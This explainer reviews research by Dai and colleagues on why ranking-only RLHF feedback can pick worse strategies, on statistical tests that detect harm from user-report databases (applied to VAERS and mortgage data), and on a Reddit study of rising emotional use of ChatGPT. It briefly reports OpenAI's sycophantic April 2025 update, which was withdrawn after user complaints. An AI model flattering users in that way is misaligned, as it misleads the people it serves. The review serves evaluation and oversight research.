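| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

RLHF selects A, although C has the highest total. C doesn't give the best answer to any query, but it is nearly as good as A on two of them and much better on the third. Distortion is the best achievable utility divided by the utility reached when only rankings are known. Here it is 2.3/2 = 1.15.

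A different voting rule would not solve the problem. If C's utilities were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, all the rankings would stay the same, but C's total would be only 0.25 and A would be the right choice. No method that uses only rankings can choose correctly in both cases.

The paper's main theorem generalizes this. When queries far outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw, then for any starting model and any method that learns only from rankings, there is some objective for which the distortion is at least of order √m.

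A simplified version of the proof shows where √m comes from. It has 100 strategies and 1,000 queries that the trained model treats alike, divided into ten equal groups with a different strategy ranked first in each. Whatever mixture of strategies training produces, the model uses at least one of these ten top-ranked strategies no more than 10 percent of the time. Consistent with the original rankings, that strategy could be worth 1 on each of the 100 queries in its group, where every other strategy is worth almost nothing, while every strategy is worth about 0.01 on each of the other 900 queries. The trained model would then score at most about 10 + 9 = 19, but always using that strategy would score 100 + 9 = 109, nearly six times as much. The harder part of the proof is finding groups that stay nearly balanced however the model sorts its queries.

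The bound applies to the worst-case objective for a given method and leaves the constant factor unspecified, so it does not predict how much a real model loses.

The remedy is to collect some cardinal feedback, which records how good an answer is. Raters could flag especially poor answers or state how strongly they prefer one to another. The paper cites a 2021 voting result by Amanatidis and co-authors, which shows that with m candidates, asking each voter about log² m such questions keeps distortion below a constant that doesn't depend on m. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude form of cardinal feedback, since each applies to a single answer. But they come only from users who choose to react, so relying on them could bring back the bias from selective reactions.

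### Why careful reasoning can lose

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that careful reasoning is often a compromise like strategy C. Backtracking, or returning to an earlier step to check or redo it, wastes effort on easy problems but can prevent errors on hard ones. They examined the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems and found that most of the backtracking served no purpose. This suggests that models cannot easily save backtracking for the problems that need it.

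They then tested whether raters would penalize backtracking. They took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each one ten times. Where possible, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for human raters, chose between them.

With standard rating instructions, it preferred the answer without backtracking by 78 percent to 22 on MATH, but only by 52 to 41 on LiveBench, a gap that could easily be chance with at most 50 pairs. With a minimal instruction, the split was 94 to 6 on MATH and 70 to 30 on LiveBench. The backtracking answers in these pairs were also longer, but when the researchers compared the shortest answer of each kind, 56 to 78 percent of the choices still favored the one without backtracking.

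That preference is reasonable for any single pair, because a reader gains nothing from extra checking when the answer is already correct. The test excluded cases in which only the backtracking answer was right. It shows that comparisons can penalize backtracking, but not whether RLHF on a realistic mix of answers would suppress it, or whether human raters would make the same choices.

### Whether noise can reveal strength of preference

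Real raters are inconsistent, and this might help. If they chose an answer with utility u over one with utility v with probability eᵘ/(eᵘ + eᵛ), they would choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.9 about 52 percent of the time, but over one worth 0 about 73 percent of the time. Repeated comparisons would therefore reveal the size of the gap in utility, and earlier papers proved that RLHF can succeed under this rule.

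Zhao, Dai and Awasthi reply that developers would need to know the rule in advance and that, for the most part, nobody can verify it. They also doubt that noise is informative about reasoning, because raters might consistently prefer a direct answer to one that backtracks, even when the difference hardly matters.

They also prove that a similar rule removes the benefit. If raters choose the first answer with probability u/(u + v), utilities of 1 and 0.1 produce the same 91 percent preference as utilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The comparisons therefore show only the ratio of the utilities, not which queries have more at stake. Under this rule, distortion can be at least of order m. This does not mean that noise makes distortion worse, because this theorem lets some queries matter far more than others, while the √m bound holds even if every query's utilities add up to 1.

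The reply shows that noise does not solve the problem in every case, but it does not overturn the earlier results where their rule holds. Finding out which rule fits real raters requires empirical evidence.

The impossibility result also depends on a simplified model of training. It assumes that post-training only redirects strategies the model already has. The paper supports this assumption with recent experiments, but the theorem would not cover training that created new strategies. The result also assumes that every answer has a single numerical utility and that these utilities can be added across queries. Developers who already know that backtracking is useful can tell raters to reward it, and in mathematics and programming they can often check answers automatically. The limit therefore matters most for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report, where people have to judge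 the result and nobody knows in advance which strategies work best.

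## 2025 and 2026: finding harm from what users report

In papers from 2025 and 2026, Dai and various co-authors ask how people outside a company can notice harm that the company's own measures miss. For example, OpenAI's evaluations of its sycophantic update in April 2025 had looked good, but the company withdrew the update after users complained online.

### When extra reports mean extra harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes databases where people can report bad experiences with a particular system, such as a bank's lending algorithm. A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the decision was an isolated mistake or part of a pattern of discrimination. The database's administrator can look for a pattern with the paper's proposed test, which flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the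 system's users. The administrator chooses β.

A group can exceed this threshold because its members come to harm more often, or because they report more readily. To separate the two explanations, the administrator has to assume a limit on over-reporting. Suppose that the group files at most b times as many reports per harmed person as the whole population does. Its relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then at least

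β / b.

If no group over-reports by more than 25 percent, b is 1.25, and a group that files 1.75 times as many reports as expected has at least 1.4 times the average risk.

In a made-up example, 400 of a system's 10,000 users are harmed, and the database receives 40 reports, or one for every ten harmed people. One group has 1,000 members, or 10 percent of users, but files seven reports, or 17.5 percent of the total. If the group files at most 1.25 reports for every ten harmed members, at least 56 of its members were harmed, a rate of at least 5.6 percent, compared with 4 percent for all users. But if it files two reports for every ten harmed members, only 35 were harmed, a rate of 3.5 percent, which is below average.

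Unequal reporting rates pose the same difficulty as unequal feedback rates in recommenders, though the paper does not discuss recommenders. Reporting rates are also harder to correct for. A platform knows how often it has shown an item, so it can estimate how often people react to it. The administrator of a database knows how many people belong to a group, but not how many of them were harmed but did not report it. The limit b therefore has to come from outside the reports.

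Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate a group's absolute rate of harm, which requires assumptions about false reports. Let T be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and F the rate at which unharmed members do, both divided by the average reporting rate for the whole population. If T is larger than F, the share of the group that came to harm is at least

(β − F)/(T − F).

With β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, at least half the group came to harm.

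### Checking after every report

An administrator would want to check for a pattern whenever a new report arrives, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. Repeating one after every report will eventually produce a false alarm. An anytime-valid test can be repeated after every report without raising its false-alarm rate above the stated level.

One of the paper's tests works like a bet. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of users and β is 2, so the threshold is 20 percent of reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Her money grows by 80 percent whenever a report comes from the group and shrinks by 20 percent whenever it comes from anyone else. If the group files exactly 20 percent of the reports, she neither gains nor loses on average, and her chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, however long she plays. A test that raises an alarm when she reaches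 $10 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent.

If the group actually files half of the reports, she reaches the target after about 13 reports. An administrator who tests 29 groups at once must raise the target to $290 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10 percent, but she needs only about 31 reports to reach it because her money grows exponentially. In the paper's version, the size of the bet adapts to earlier reports.

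The paper also uses a simpler test, which counts a group's reports and allows a margin for chance. A strict version has a guarantee that holds for any number of reports. A faster version uses a smaller margin, but its guarantee is only approximate and requires many reports.

### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database, collects reports of possible side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. Dai and colleagues ran their tests on its historical reports to see how soon the tests would have detected that young men faced a higher risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. They set β to 2, assuming that unharmed people in any group report at no more than twice the average rate.

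Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The fast counting test needed 34 reports, which VAERS had received by February 22, 2021. The betting test needed 61 reports, reached on March 23, and the strict counting test needed 69, reached on March 28. With β = 3, the tests flagged this group between March 30 and April 20. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May at β = 2, around the time regulators authorized a vaccine for ages 12 to 15. Studies confirming that young men were the most affected group appeared later in 2021 and in 2022.

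The researchers had some benefit of hindsight because they already knew to look for myocarditis, but they suggest that doctors' case studies in early 2021 could have prompted an administrator to look for it too. The tests also compare groups with each other rather than with unvaccinated people, so they would flag a group that often develops myocarditis for other reasons. An alarm therefore calls for further investigation but does not establish that the vaccine is the cause.

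For mortgages, the team had lending records but no reports. Martinez and Kirchner, writing for The Markup in 2021, had found large racial disparities in US loan approvals from 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took data from three large lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a loan denial as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They simulated three patterns of reporting among rejected applicants. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports.

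| Who reports | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was denied | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups did face more harm, even when most reports came from people who had not suffered that harm. But demanding a larger excess by raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26, and in one run the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

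The fast counting test was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and reports mostly from applicants with poor finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had a relative risk of only 1.05. The formula allows this because some groups in the simulation filed up to 2.7 times as many reports per harmed person as the average, so a 1.6-fold excess guaranteed a relative risk of only about 0.6. In the same setting, the betting test flagged groups with a relative risk of 1.71 but needed 1,688 reports.

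When two groups have the same relative excess of reports, the tests tend to flag the larger one first, so discrimination against small minorities may take the longest to detect.

### The case for collecting reports about AI

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, first released in 2025, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems need databases of this kind. They contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns across complaints. VAERS staff look for such patterns and have discovered side effects that way. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, which reveal little about how any one product behaves. Under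 the proposal, an administrator would collect reports about one system, analyze them continuously and act on certain results. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

The paper acknowledges that people might try to manipulate such a database or never use it, that developers might ignore the findings, and that outside auditors often run out of money. It also explains why social media is a poor substitute. Sycophancy affected many kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots, so complaints about it spread easily. Problems that affect few people, or that take weeks of conversation to develop, are less likely to go viral.

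### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Social media can still provide evidence where no reporting system exists. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai and colleagues analyzed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. To find topics without choosing them in advance, they used an embedding model to turn each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to reconstruct each list from at most four of 128 features, which encouraged each feature to capture something that many posts had in common. They used a language model to describe each feature in words based on examples, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".

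The team discarded 42 features that were generic, rare, or about images or product releases. For each of the remaining 86, the language model judged which posts fit its description. The researchers then calculated each feature's daily share of posts, smoothed it over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the bends that appeared in at least half of the resamples.

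The shares of posts about therapy and about emotional attachment both began rising faster on May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Posts about therapy rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both.

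The May date is approximate. The neighboring release dates on the list were January 10 and July 30, 2024, so a rise that began in April or early June could also have produced a bend in May. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in April, which might also have encouraged attachment. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim about GPT-4o.

The number of posts about an activity also doesn't reliably measure how often people do it. Posts about programming fell from 5.0 to 1.6 percent over the three years, and posts about education from 5.1 to 1.2 percent. The paper's explanation is that these uses had become too ordinary to post about, or that the discussion had moved to specialized forums. Reddit users are also younger, whiter, more male and more educated than the general population. The study excluded posts with fewer than two comments and gave more weight to posts with more votes and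 comments when extracting topics, so its findings about users' concerns depend partly on which posts other people reacted to.

Data on actual use suggest a smaller share. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a study of 1.5 million conversations. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 1.9 percent of messages in that study concerned relationships and personal reflection. That share is small, but it amounts to about 48 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. The Reddit paper gives the figure as 1.9 percent twice and 1.8 percent once, apparently by mistake.

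Other evidence supports the upward trend. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users and found growing use for mental health and companionship. Chowdhury and Garimella also studied donated conversations and found that emotional engagement grew over time.

Growth in these uses is not necessarily harmful. About 20 percent of the posts about therapy alone included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts. The study counts topics and does not measure whether people were better or worse off.

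The strength of users' feelings became clearer when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. In the week after the release, 1,332 posts were complaints about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of these (30.5 percent) involved emotional engagement. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the small share of emotional messages in OpenAI's data, and see the gap as some evidence of how much these uses matter to people. The comparison is loose because it compares posts by upset users with messages by all users. Also, only 164 of the 406 posts, or 12 percent of all the complaints, carried the study's standard therapy or companionship label. The researchers added the other 242 after a closer look at two of the complaint topics, for example because the posts expressed grief over lost conversations.

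A separate analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest found emotional attachment in about 27 percent, as The Decoder reported. The analysis attributed the protest mainly to the forced switch, which gave users no choice of model.

### Whether anyone could have noticed sooner

The Reddit paper also proposes a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation). It starts with a topic model trained on the forum's first 16 weeks of posts. As new posts arrive, one anytime-valid test checks whether the model still describes them well, and triggers retraining if the model's error grows by more than 5 percent. Other tests check whether selected topics have become over 5 percent more common. All the tests use the betting method described above.

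Dai and colleagues ran PuLSE on the historical posts, and it retrained the topic model in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. If PuLSE had used the April 2024 model to monitor three topics, including therapy, it would have raised an alert on October 29, 2024 about emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant. If it had monitored only the therapy topic, the alert would have come on October 20. If it had monitored all 64 topics, the alert would have come in mid-December, still four months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

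These dates depend on choices that were easier to make in hindsight. The researchers picked the therapy topic by hand, knowing that it would grow. The first topic model also had a therapy topic, but tests on it never raised an alert, probably because it described later posts about therapy poorly. The closest topic in the September 2023 model was medical and psychological advice. An alert for that topic would have come between late November 2024 and late May 2025, depending on when the test began and how many topics it covered.

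The statistical guarantee limits false alarms about topics that have not grown, but it does not show which growing topics matter. An alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time as the one about therapy, and somebody would have had to decide which deserved attention.

PuLSE compares each topic with its own past, so it can detect growth even if people who use ChatGPT for therapy always post less often than other users. But posts would also increase if AI therapy became less embarrassing to talk about, and PuLSE cannot distinguish this from an increase in use.

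According to the paper's abstract, the alert would have come months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the impact. But according to its appendix, OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o already discussed emotional reliance and noted language suggesting that some users might be forming connections with the model. The appendix also includes a Washington Post article about AI therapy from October 25, four days before the hypothetical alert.

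In March 2025, OpenAI published research that included an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reported that very heavy use correlated with signs of dependence and that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

An alert in October 2024 would therefore have added statistical evidence of a trend to earlier warnings, at a time when most news coverage relied on personal stories. OpenAI may not have needed the alert. In August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been closely tracking such uses "for the past year or so". But people outside OpenAI could not see that data, and a public monitor would have let them see the trend.
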